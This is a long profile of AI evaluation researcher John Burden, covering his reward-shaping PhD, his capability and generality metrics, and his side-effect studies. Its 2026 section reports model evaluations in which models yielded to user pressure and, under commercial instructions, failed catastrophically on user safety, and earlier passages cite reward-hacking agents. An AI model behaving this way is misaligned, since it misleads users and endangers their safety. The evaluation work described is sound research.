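# John Burden: from reinforcement learning at York to AI evaluation at Cambridge

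## Who is John Burden, and how did he come to study AI evaluation?

John Burden is a computer scientist who works on AI evaluation, which means finding out what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, and what risks it poses. He earned a doctorate at the University of York, moved to the University of Cambridge in 2020, and by February 2026 was publishing as a researcher at Prolific, a company that recruits participants for studies. He wrote most of his papers with co-authors, and other people led some of the larger ones.

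Much of AI evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A system's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Scores can rank systems, but they don't show which tasks a system failed: one that scores 80% may have failed the hardest fifth of the tasks or a scattering of easy ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which introduces an evaluation method that Burden and 25 co-authors published, also argues that benchmark scores don't explain a system's failures or reliably predict how it will do on new tasks. Burden has worked on these problems since 2020, but he trained in a different part of AI, making agents learn faster.

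### Oxford and York

Burden completed an integrated undergraduate and master's degree in computer science at Oriel College, Oxford, in 2017, then went to York for a PhD. He gave this account in *Meet the Researcher* (2020), an interview with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), his first employer in Cambridge.

Burden's doctorate was in reinforcement learning, in which a program acting in an environment (the agent) receives numerical rewards and learns to increase them. His thesis, *Automating Abstraction For Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2020), begins with the standard difficulty that the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Ten variables with ten possible values each make ten billion situations, too many for an agent to visit each one often enough to learn what to do there. A human expert can add extra rewards as hints,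 but experts are expensive and make mistakes. The thesis is about having the agent work out the hints itself, using a coarse map of the environment built from its own experience.

Burden had several supervisors during the project. An early one was Daniel Kudenko, his co-author on the papers behind the thesis. By April 2020, *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) listed Kudenko's address as the L3S Research Center in Hannover, Germany, which probably explains the change of supervisor. In his acknowledgements, Burden thanks Kudenko for support that continued long after the official supervision ended. James Cussens and Victoria Hodge took over, and Rob Alexander helped near the end. Burden says the subject was outside the main research interests of all three. The thesis is dated December 2020, and Burden deposited the examined version in the university's online repository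 on 14 July 2021, when he had already been working in Cambridge for a year.

### A job about generality and risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies existential risks, which are those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI may be one of them. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a book chapter on the history of this concern, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone define "AI existential safety" as preventing AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral weight to human extinction. They expect such risks to come more from future systems, which would be more capable and more general than those of the time.

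CSER appointed Burden to a postdoctoral post from 1 July 2020 on a project about generality, *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, according to its page of that name. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, led the project. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded it. The institute's page of the same title (2023) gives a recommended grant of $220,000 and lists only Hernández-Orallo as primary investigator.

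Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with something like the breadth of human intelligence. A "paradigm" in the project's sense is a way of building or using AI. Reinforcement learning is one, and an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, is another. The project started from a simple worry, which was that breadth itself might be dangerous. CSER's example contrasts a machine translation system with a personal assistant at home that takes over more and more daily tasks. It is fairly easy to list the ways a translator can go wrong, and much harder for the assistant. The project's three research questions, put a little more plainly than in the original, were:

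1. How should researchers define generality: by the tasks a system can do, by the goals it can reach, or by its dominance over others? How does generality relate to capability, to computing resources and finally to risk?
2. Which trade-offs are safe between a general system of limited capability and a narrower one of higher capability, and what does that imply for automation?
3. Can a picture of AI growing in breadth replace the usual one, in which a single quantity called performance explodes, and would that help in finding safer ways to build powerful systems?

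No one can answer these questions without measuring generality separately from a system's overall performance, so a grant about risk paid largely for work on measurement. Burden's background fitted this work reasonably well, and he already knew one of the leaders, Hernández-Orallo. While Burden was still at York, the two had written a paper on how capability and generality bear on safety.

Three months into the job, Burden told CSER that the word "intelligence" was poorly understood and probably needed splitting into smaller components. He named two, capability (how much a system can solve in total) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it handles well). He expected to borrow from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities through tests, and said the team was mainly looking for relationships between capability, generality and safety.

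He also said he was drawn in because most existing ways of measuring intelligence were "overtly biocentric" and didn't compare even different animal species well. He thought future machine minds could be far stranger than any animal, so nobody really knew when an AI system might become a large-scale danger. The Future of Life Institute's *John Burden*, a profile from his time at CSER, lists among his interests making AI systems less likely to cause negative side effects, which are damage an agent does to its surroundings while pursuing its assigned goal. Such damage arises readily in reinforcement learning, because an agent has no reason to avoid breaking things unless the reward gives it one.

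### The Leverhulme Centre and Kinds of Intelligence

Burden's other base in Cambridge was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Armstrong, in *AI* (2017), reported that the centre had opened the previous October with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, as a collaboration between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its remit overlaps with CSER's but starts from a different place. CSER studies catastrophes, whatever their cause. CFI studies AI, and its stated mission, as given in CSaP's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), University of Cambridge*, is to build a community of researchers from many disciplines, with links to technologists and policymakers, so that people make the best of AI's opportunities. (CSaP is Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.)

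At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), he worked in the Kinds of Intelligence programme, which studies human, animal and machine minds together. CFI's *Kinds of intelligence* describes the programme's long-term aim as mapping the space of possible intelligences, whether biological, artificial or hybrid, partly to better predict the development of AGI and judge its benefits and risks. Its projects range from consciousness and creativity to an "Atlas of Intelligences" that collects research on minds from hagfish to magpies. The programme suited Burden, who had complained that measures of intelligence were too tied to particular creatures.

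One strand looks at what AI research can learn from animals, and the reverse. The programme's description lists object permanence (knowing that a hidden object still exists), intuitive physics and learning from a single example as areas where AI couldn't compete with even simple organisms. The page is undated and the comparison is now old, but animal research is useful for evaluation whichever is ahead. Psychologists can't ask a crow what it understands, so they have to design tasks that it can pass only if it has the ability in question, and then rule out simpler ways of passing. Evaluators of AI have much the same problem, even with systems that can talk, because a model's description of its own abilities is weak evidence of what it will do.

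The project that put this into practice was RECOG-AI, short for Robust Evaluation of Cognitive Capabilities and Generality in Artificial Intelligence. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it for two years, from 2021 to 2023, to produce a framework and benchmarks for measuring what AI systems are capable of. Burden was a senior research fellow on it. His main collaborators there came from quite different fields:

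- Hernández-Orallo had long worked on tests that could apply to humans, animals and machines alike, and on using psychometrics to build them. He links the Paradigms project to most of Burden's later work on measurement.
- Lucy Cheke is a comparative psychologist at Cambridge. She brought experience of testing animals and young children, who can't follow written instructions or report what they know.
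- Ryan Burnell came from cognitive psychology and was a research associate on the project for its full length. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Ryan Burnell* describes his work as applying theories and methods from cognitive science to make AI evaluation more robust. He has since moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London.
- Konstantinos Voudouris, then a research assistant and student fellow, worked on carrying experiments from animal cognition over to artificial agents in simulated environments.
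- Danaja Rutar brought developmental psychology, and in particular research on how infants learn.

Burden contributed knowledge of how learning agents work and how to build and train them. He rose to become co-director of the programme. An earlier University of Cambridge page lists the philosopher Marta Halina as programme director and Henry Shevlin as a postdoctoral researcher. CFI's later list has Shevlin and Burden as co-directors, and Burden also as a senior research fellow.

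### Where he works now

Cambridge's websites conflict on which posts Burden holds now, and none of the profiles is dated. The profile from the university's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) lists him as an affiliated fellow there, programme co-director at CFI, senior research fellow on RECOG-AI and senior research associate on Solid Foundations, a CSER project. CSaP's profile also presents the CSER post as current. But CSER's own page calls him a "Former Senior Research Associate", and it should count for more on this point because CSER was the employer. The CHIA profile also looks out of date, since it lists him as working on a project that ended in 2023.

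His 2026 papers are better evidence. *Pressure Reveals Character* (February 2026) and *The Missing Red Line* (March 2026), both by Petrova and Burden, list Prolific as their only affiliation and give company email addresses. Prolific's page for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, *Your models are outgrowing your evaluations*, calls them "Prolific researchers".

One paper from the same year suggests that Burden was still at Cambridge. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, lists him under the same institution as Jonathan Prunty, whom Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr Jonathan Prunty* places at CFI. That address probably predates Burden's move. Journal papers often keep the address at which an author did the work, and dblp's *John Burden*, a bibliography of computer science papers, lists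 a preprint by the same team under 2025. Burden most likely left his Cambridge job for Prolific some time before February 2026, though he may have kept an honorary tie to CFI or CHIA.

Prolific is an unusual place for an AI researcher to work, but it makes sense for one who studies evaluation. The company finds participants for other people's research, including professionals who are hard to reach. In *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research*, Grove quotes the company's Dr Bradley on how difficult it can be to recruit people such as lawyers. Prolific's AI research group works on what the company's *Measuring AI through human experience* calls the science of evaluation, including whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure and how models behave when a commercial or social incentive conflicts with the safe answer.

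For the February paper, Burden and its first author, Nora Petrova, built 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty under pressure to accepting human correction. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator and presses the model to drop a sound criticism of a business plan. The model passes if it maintains the criticism. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversations of 24 models from 1 to 5, and people recruited through Prolific checked its judgement on 50 of the conversations. Their average scores correlated closely with Claude's (0.84). But agreement between Claude and the human majority on which bad behaviours had occurred was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

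Burden still uses the psychometric approach of 2020. Petrova and Burden applied factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists use to see whether many test results reflect a few underlying traits, and found that models which did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others. They liken this to the general factor in human intelligence research. The result is suggestive, but the sample was small, with fewer models than behaviours. One judge also scored everything, so any consistent bias in the judge's scoring would make the scores for different behaviours more correlated. Burnell had earlier used the same method on the abilities of 29 language models and found three factors instead of one.

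The March paper tested eight models whose instructions included commercial aims, such as maximising sales, in conversations where the user's safety was at stake. In one, a diabetic asked about high-sugar supplements. Six models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios, and one had no catastrophic failures. Petrova and Burden found that the models grew no more reluctant as the possible harm rose from minor to life-threatening. Both papers measure what a model tends to do when something pushes it towards bad behaviour, whereas Burden went to Cambridge to measure what models are capable of.

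## What did his York doctorate show?

Burden tested the hypothesis that an agent can learn a simplified version of its task from its own experience, with little help from an expert, and use that version to reach a satisfactory solution sooner. His results support this fairly well for small control problems. On a racing game, the simplified version helped the agent, but building it took more time than it saved.

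Agents need this help because basic methods such as Q-learning have to fill in a table with one entry, or Q-value, for each action in each situation ("state"). Each entry estimates the total reward that will follow. After every step, the agent nudges one entry towards the reward it just got plus its best estimate for the next state. The table grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions (position and speed, for example), so it soon becomes too large to fill in. Burden changed the rewards rather than the learning method.

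### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards can easily backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that was rewarded for moving towards its goal. It rode in small circles, which earned it unlimited reward without ever reaching the goal.

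Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. Every state has a potential, a number that roughly measures how promising the state is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to a lower one. In Burden's thesis, the potentials come from a coarse copy of the task.

The standard description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. An abstract Markov decision process has the same parts but far fewer states. A state abstraction maps each detailed state s to a coarse state s̄. If the coarse copy is small, value iteration can solve it, by recomputing the value of each state from its neighbours until the numbers settle. The value V(s̄) then serves as the potential, and a move from s̄ to s̄′ earns an extra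 reward of

F = ω(γV(s̄′) − V(s̄))

Here ω is a scaling constant, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This formula is from chapter 4 of the thesis. Chapter 3 has the two values in the opposite order, which would reward moving away from the goal. That is presumably a slip, because *Using Uniform State Abstractions For Reward Shaping With Reinforcement Learning*, the 2018 workshop paper by Burden and Kudenko on which that chapter is based, has them in the usual order.

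For example, suppose V is minus the number of moves to the goal in the coarse copy, with γ = 0.99 and ω = 1. An agent that steps from five moves away to four receives 0.99 × (−4) − (−5) = 1.04. If it steps back, it receives 0.99 × (−5) − (−4) = −0.95.

Over a whole episode almost all of this cancels. Writing Φ for the potential ωV, the discounted sum of the extra rewards over T steps is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

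Each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The goal has potential zero, so the total is −Φ₀, or 5 in the example, whatever route the agent took. The agent that stepped forward and back gained 0.0995 from those two steps (1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95). But it starts the rest of its journey two steps late, so discounting reduces the 5 it will earn on the way to 4.9005, and the total is again 5. Since every policy gets the same bonus from a given start, the best policy without shaping is still the best with it.

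Shaping changes what the agent tries first. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that, for agents that use a table, shaping is equivalent to filling in the potentials as first guesses before learning starts. A bad potential can therefore slow learning, even though it can't change which policies are best. Burden adds that when several policies are equally good, nobody can say which one the agent will settle on, and it could be more or less safe than the one it would have found without shaping.

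He also holds that the guarantee carries over to his own methods, but this is probably only approximately true. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including when a time limit ends it. The tasks in Burden's second study all have time limits, but he describes setting the potential to zero only at goals. He also describes giving the extra reward only when the agent changes coarse state, whereas exact cancellation needs a small adjustment on the steps in between.

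### Square tiles against hand-drawn rooms

Burden's first study asked how good the coarse copy has to be. In a game called Flag Collection, an agent moves one cell at a time through a walled grid, picks up flags and carries them to a goal. It earns 100 for picking up a flag and, at the goal, 1,000 for each flag collected. (Other steps cost 1 in the thesis and nothing in the 2018 paper.)

Burden ran his agents on six grids. One was standard, one was the same grid with each cell enlarged to three by three cells, and one was mostly open space. Another had long thin rooms, which he chose because they fit square tiles badly. The last two shared a room layout, but one had many openings between rooms and the other had few. He covered each grid with square tiles, typically from 3×3 to 10×10 cells, and treated each tile as one coarse state. For comparison, he divided each grid into rooms by hand and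 ran an agent with no shaping. Each agent completed each grid ten times.

Agents did better with shaping from any of the tilings than with no shaping. Many tilings worked about as well as the hand-drawn rooms, and with some the agent learned faster. Burden's explanation is that smaller tiles have more borders, so the agent crosses one more often and gets more guidance. But smaller tiles also make the coarse copy slower to solve. On the standard grid, 5×5 tiles took roughly as long to solve as the rooms and performed similarly. Agents did less well on the enlarged grid, where they tended to get stuck without the last flag, with both hand-drawn rooms and tiles.

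Square tiles ignore walls. Suppose tile B lies between A and C, and a wall runs through the middle of B. On the coarse map the best route is A to B to C, but the wall blocks it. An agent that enters B to fetch a flag has to go back through A and take the long way round, and the shaping penalises it for going back.

Burden replies that the coarse model never controls the agent. It can only add or subtract reward for moves the agent makes, so it can't push the agent through a wall. The penalty for returning to A deters the agent until the larger reward at the goal propagates back through the Q-values and outweighs it. He accepts that this may slow learning, but although many tiles in his experiments straddled walls, the benefit of shaping outweighed any slowdown.

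A more serious problem is that the shaped agents had extra information. Their coarse model included which tiles held flags, where the goal was and which tiles connected, all of which the unshaped agent had to discover. Burden says he therefore can't claim an improvement over the ordinary algorithm. The thesis is stricter here than the 2018 paper, which counted only the coarse rewards as outside knowledge. The fair comparison is between tiles and rooms, where both agents had the same information. It supports the narrower conclusion that crude square tiles can replace careful human labelling.

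That could still save money. Burden's closest price comparison was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which charged $870 for 1,000 image segmentations. Even on these small grids, he took longer to draw the rooms than the computer took to solve the finest tiling.

### Letting the agent draw the map

The second study removed most of the outside knowledge. Burden and Kudenko published it in 2020, and the thesis calls the method Uniform Partition State Abstraction (UPSA). It has four steps:

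1. Partition. Cut every state dimension into equal intervals. For a car with a position and a velocity, 50 intervals each give 2,500 coarse states.
2. Explore. Let the agent wander without learning anything, mostly choosing the action it has tried least in that region, and record every move from one coarse state to another.
3. Build and solve. Turn each recorded move into an available action in the coarse model, usually at a cost of 1, give the goal states a value of zero, and run value iteration.
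4. Shape. Train the real agent with the resulting potentials. This agent was a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network.

In the coarse model, every recorded move always succeeds, even if the real environment is random. This is harmless because the agent never plans with the model and only receives a reward for a move after making it. A person still has to choose the number of intervals and describe the goal, but the description can be loose. In one task, the goal was any coarse state whose centre had both coordinates above 0.9.

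The method extends MultiGrid Reinforcement Learning, which Marek Grześ and Kudenko published in 2008. MultiGrid also divides the state space into coarse cells, but it learns their values gradually while the agent is training, so its early potentials are poor. That worked when the agent learned slowly from a table. A DQN generalises from each experience to many states, and Burden and Kudenko argue that it has largely finished learning before MultiGrid's potentials become useful. UPSA can include a move after a single observation, and it finishes computing its potentials before the DQN starts.

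They tested both methods and an unshaped DQN on three standard tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Puddle World, the agent crosses a plane while avoiding puddles. In Catcher, it moves a paddle to intercept falling squares. UPSA clearly outperformed the other two on all three tasks. MultiGrid slightly improved the DQN's performance on Puddle World and Catcher but somewhat worsened it on Mountain Car.

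This is the best evidence in the thesis for its hypothesis. The graphs plot reward against elapsed time and include the exploration phase, so they count the time the method spends on preparation. The results still call for some caution. Burden and Kudenko tuned the shared settings to suit the plain DQN, which favours the baseline, but they also tuned UPSA's own settings for its performance on these same tasks. MultiGrid was designed for tables, so its poor results partly reflect the adaptation they made to it.

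The thesis is also inconsistent about the size of the coarse models. According to the text, each task had 2,500 coarse states and value iteration took less than ten seconds. The table of settings gives the same number of states for Mountain Car and Puddle World (50 × 50), but for Catcher it lists 20 × 10 × 20 × 10, which is 40,000. The 2020 paper has the same table. This shouldn't affect the comparison, since solving time counts against UPSA in the graphs, but anyone reproducing the Catcher result would need to know which figure is right.

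Catcher has only four dimensions. The number of coarse states still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method fails on images, where every pixel is a dimension.

### Compressing a racing game

For the third study, Burden used Car Racing, in which an agent receives a 96 × 96 pixel image and steers around a randomly generated track. Dividing each greyscale pixel's range into just two intervals would give 2^9216 coarse states, a number with more than 2,700 digits. Burden therefore replaced the grid with an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct the image from it. To do this well, the network has to keep the image's most important features, such as the position of the track. He used the 128 numbers in the middle layer as the coarse state and called the method Latent Property State Abstraction (LPSA).

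Training had three stages. First, a car driving at random, with a preference for accelerating, collected images for the auto-encoder. Second, a DQN learned to drive for 8,000 episodes using only the compressed images. Its value estimates became the potentials. Third, a new DQN learned from the full greyscale images for another 8,000 episodes, with those potentials shaping its rewards. For the abstraction, a person had to specify only the size of the middle layer, although the preference for accelerating and the random starting positions on the track were also human choices.

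Averaged over 25 runs, the shaped agent learned much faster at first than a plain DQN and ended with a similar score. The agent that saw only compressed images soon plateaued at a lower score. Burden concludes that the faster learning came from the shaping, not from the compressed game being easier to learn.

However, the comparison leaves out the first two stages. The shaped agent's potentials were already based on 8,000 episodes of driving, while the plain DQN started from nothing. The graphs also plot results by episode instead of by time. Episodes in this game get longer as the agent improves, and the shaped agent ran at 13.4 steps per second against 18.5 for the plain DQN. Burden acknowledges that the time spent on preparation outweighed the gain in this game. He thought running the preparation in parallel could fix this but didn't try it, and he presents the result as a proof of concept.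 The study shows that an abstraction the agent learns for itself can contain useful guidance, but not that an agent starting from scratch would finish sooner.

Burden also compared LPSA with World Models, a 2018 method by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that also compresses the images. World Models scored slightly lower after about 24 hours of training, but it learns by evolutionary search and played under different stopping rules, and Burden doesn't claim that either method is better. Sajjad Kamali Siahroudi, who adapted the World Models code for this test, co-wrote a 2021 workshop paper on LPSA with Burden and Kudenko.

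### Later work, and a turn towards testing

Other researchers seem to have pursued the aim of the thesis more than its methods. At least one later paper cites LPSA, but only in a list of work that uses auto-encoders in reinforcement learning. In *APF+* (2025), an agent learns its own potential function for high-dimensional games. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its guidance from a model trained on images and text, and keeps improving the potentials throughout training. The field is still active, and Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares twelve families of methods.

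Kudenko has kept working on shaping, and one of his later results suggests that a good abstraction isn't enough. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25 × 25 grid the best possible potentials, the true values of the states. When all its Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. It did much better when they started at zero. How much the potentials from Burden's methods help also depends on the agent's starting Q-values and on the size of the ordinary rewards.

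Burden made three suggestions for future work. Two would extend his methods, one by training the coarse and detailed agents side by side and the other by stacking several levels of abstraction. The third addresses a weakness of the whole thesis, that most of his tasks barely changed from one episode to the next. He imagines a Mountain Car whose hill changes shape, or whose car changes weight, and asks whether one abstraction could work for all the variants.

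Answering that requires a way to score an agent across many tasks of unequal difficulty. Burden proposes borrowing one from item response theory, a statistical theory of testing. It would separately score each agent's capability and generality, which his first Cambridge project tried to relate to safety. He then asks whether an abstraction with low capability but high generality might be a better guide than a more capable, narrower one, and whether general abstractions would produce more general agents. He thought artificial general intelligence would require overcoming narrow specialisation.

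## How did he and his colleagues measure capability and generality?

Burden's suggestion of scoring agents separately on capability and generality came from an earlier position paper, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (2020). In it, Burden and Hernández-Orallo complained that writers on AI risk talk about a "level" of intelligence without defining it. They proposed three quantities instead, capability, generality and control, and asked how each affects risk. Burden's later projects still plotted success against difficulty, but used richer descriptions of what makes a task difficult.

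### A curve in place of a score

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. It gives every question a difficulty and every test-taker an ability, and estimates both from the answers. In its simplest form, someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and more able test-takers have a higher chance. Plotting one test-taker's success rate against difficulty gives the agent characteristic curve, which usually starts high and falls as the questions get harder.

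Burden and Hernández-Orallo define capability as the area under this curve. In their example, a learning agent averages 0.28 across its tasks and has a capability of 3.32. If someone adds a million impossible tasks to the test, the average drops to almost nothing, but the area doesn't change, because the curve was already at zero for tasks that hard.

Generality is how steeply the curve falls. The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal. Some cells may be pits, which the agent can't leave. A grid's difficulty is 1 minus the success rate of an agent that moves at random, so if that agent reaches the goal 30% of the time, the difficulty is 0.7.

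Suppose agent A solves every grid up to difficulty 0.5 and none beyond, while agent B solves half the grids at every level. Both have a capability of 0.5, and if the test has equally many grids at each level, both score 50%. But A's curve drops vertically at 0.5 and B's is flat, so A has the highest possible generality and B has none. Anyone using A can tell from a grid's difficulty whether A will solve it, whereas B fails half of even the easiest grids.

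A sharper drop in performance means more generality only when the agents compared have similar capability. The agent with the later, sharper drop then fails fewer of the easy tasks. This is a fairly limited notion of generality, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo accept that it doesn't show whether a system can handle very different kinds of task.

The difficulty scale is defined so that a random walker succeeds at a rate of 1 − h on grids of difficulty h. Its curve is therefore a straight line from 1 down to 0. If the grids cover the whole range of difficulty, the area under that line is 0.5, the same as for A and B, yet the paper expects a random walker to have low capability. The area under a curve means little unless the reader knows how the difficulty scale was built, and much of the later work is about building better scales.

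### Does more control mean less risk?

Control is about how predictable an agent's behaviour is. Its measure uses entropy, which is high when an agent's visits are spread unpredictably over many cells and low when it keeps to one path. In a single grid μ, control is the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the states the agent π is expected to visit. The overall figures are

Control: C(π) = average of [H_max − H(μ, π)] over grids where π succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ

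Risk: Υ(π) = average of P(π falls into a pit in μ) over all grids

where δ is a small failure rate that the evaluator chooses.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control means less risk. Since the maximum entropy is fixed, an agent with more control must have lower entropy in the grids where it succeeds. It therefore strays less from the successful path and is less likely to fall into a pit.

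The weakness is that the two averages cover different grids. An agent in a pit can't reach the goal, so in any grid that counts towards control, the chance of falling into a pit is δ or less. If δ is 0.05, extra control in those grids can't reduce the risk by more than five percentage points. The rest of the risk comes from grids that don't count towards control. An agent that goes straight to the goal in half the grids and straight into a pit in the other half has high control and a risk of 0.5, while one that wanders on its way to every goal but never enters a pit has less control and no risk.

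So the claim doesn't follow from the definitions, though it may tend to hold if agents that behave erratically in familiar grids also do so in unfamiliar ones. The paper reports no experiment on the grid that would settle this. It does add that deliberate behaviour is reassuring only when the agent's goals fit people's safety standards, and that capable, general agents may still pose a high risk.

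### Damage in SafeLife

At Cambridge, Burden used SafeLife, a set of grid games, to test the link between ability and safety. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the games in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to measure negative side effects as well as reward. The boards follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so one careless move can destroy a pattern some distance away.

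For the 2021 study, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, chose a task where the agent builds living cells in marked places and then walks to an exit. Green patterns already on the board should survive, but the reward takes no account of them. To measure the damage, the software runs the finished board forward 1,000 steps and compares it with a board on which the agent never existed. A score of 0 means that the green cells are undisturbed and 1 that they are all gone. (The score can exceed 1 if the agent's building makes green cells multiply.)

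They trained two standard learning algorithms, the DQN that Burden had used at York and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes at each of 13 difficulty settings.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Average reward | Side-effect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.268 |
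| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
| Random moves | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

The best PPO agent passed about 16 times as many tasks as the weakest DQN and did about the same damage. The weakest DQN had the lowest side-effect score, probably because it moved around so little. It explored about 7% of the board, compared with 15% for the best PPO agent. Burden and colleagues conclude that extra training made the agents much more capable without making them correspondingly safer. The small gaps in the last column are weak evidence, because the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs.

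For PPO, damage rose as the reward in an episode went from 0 to about 0.4 of the maximum, then fell again, a pattern the averages don't show. Burden and colleagues guess that in the middle episodes the agent only partly knows what to do. PPO agents also did more damage when they explored more, which roughly fits the 2020 claim about control. But the boards may explain some of this, because very small ones could have no green cells, which made them easy to finish and impossible to damage.

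If partial knowledge is dangerous, an agent could act more carefully when it is unsure. The same three researchers tested this idea in *How Sure to Be Safe?* (2022), a workshop paper that used SafeLife and a second environment called Vase World. They added a wrapper to existing agents that measured the agent's confidence in one of two ways and switched to a safety policy when confidence fell below a threshold. Some wrapped agents achieved combinations of performance and safety that the unwrapped agents couldn't match, which extended the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between the two. The paper also found that the size of the side effects depended on how difficult the task was.

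The wrapper has the advantage of not needing a list of things the agent mustn't break. But it can help only when the agent is uncertain in the situations where it might cause damage. An agent that is sure of the shortest route and indifferent to the vase standing on it would stay above the threshold.

### From one difficulty to several

A single difficulty scale can't show why an agent fails. An agent that misses a small piece of food at the far end of a room may have poor sight or poor navigation. In *Not a Number* (2022), Burnell, Burden and colleagues looked for task features that should make success steadily more or less likely, and plotted success against several of them at once in "agent characteristic grids". They illustrated this with results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that adapted its tasks from experiments on animals and children. It was held in Animal-AI, a 3D world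 where an agent has a first-person view and moves among rewards, obstacles and dangers. Entrants saw the possible objects in advance but not the tests.

Burden then led the work on turning such grids into estimates of ability. He and five colleagues from RECOG-AI described the method, the measurement layout, in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). They applied it to 68 competition entrants on 69 fairly simple tasks:

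1. Describe each task by its features. Here these were the size of the reward, its distance, whether it started behind the agent, and whether it was to the left or right.
2. List what the agent might bring to the task. They chose navigation ability, visual ability, a bias towards one side, and a level of random noise.
3. Write down how the two combine to produce success.
4. Work backwards. Starting from no strong assumption about an agent's abilities, a computer finds which values would best explain its passes and failures, and how uncertain they are.
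5. Work forwards. Put the estimated abilities and the features of a new task into the same formulas to predict the chance of success.

For the third step, they used the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 0.5 when x is zero:

chance of getting there = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + bias × side)

chance of seeing it = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

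The layout multiplies the two chances and then adjusts the result for noise. For example, an entrant called Juohmaru had an estimated navigation ability of 2.50 and visual ability of 0.92. If the largest possible reward lies 2.5 units straight ahead, the chances are 50% and 72%, which multiply to 36%. If it lies directly behind, the distance counts as 3.75 and the product falls to 16%.

Abilities have the same units as task features, so an ability of 2.5 refers to a distance, not a rank among entrants. The layout also estimates each agent's abilities separately, whereas ordinary item response theory needs results from a whole population.

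Burden and his colleagues tested predictions on tasks they had held back, a fifth of the total each time. For entrants who succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layout beat the obvious alternative of predicting every task from the agent's average. They point out that these entrants' results have variation to explain. The formulas probably also hurt the layout's predictions for the strongest entrants. Because visual ability is capped at 1.9, even the best possible agent facing the largest reward gets a predicted success rate of only σ(1.9), or 87%, yet five entrants passed 99% of the tasks.

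Some of the individual diagnoses are also shaky. Two entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar success rates (30% and 28%), and the paper's explanation is that Thursday was the better navigator but drifted to the right. Its estimated navigation ability was 0.71 ± 0.50, against 0.39 ± 0.33 for MadStorks. These ranges overlap, so the two may not differ in navigation ability.

### A blind test with invented agents

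No one knows the true abilities of a competition entrant, so the researchers needed agents with known abilities. They split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and simulated their results on tests of object permanence. Team B built a layout with seven abilities, including memory and coping with ramps, and tried to recover the agents' ability profiles without having seen them.

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with agents that understood hidden objects but had one specific weakness. It didn't catch the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. This is a serious gap, because researchers test object permanence largely to distinguish understanding from such tricks.

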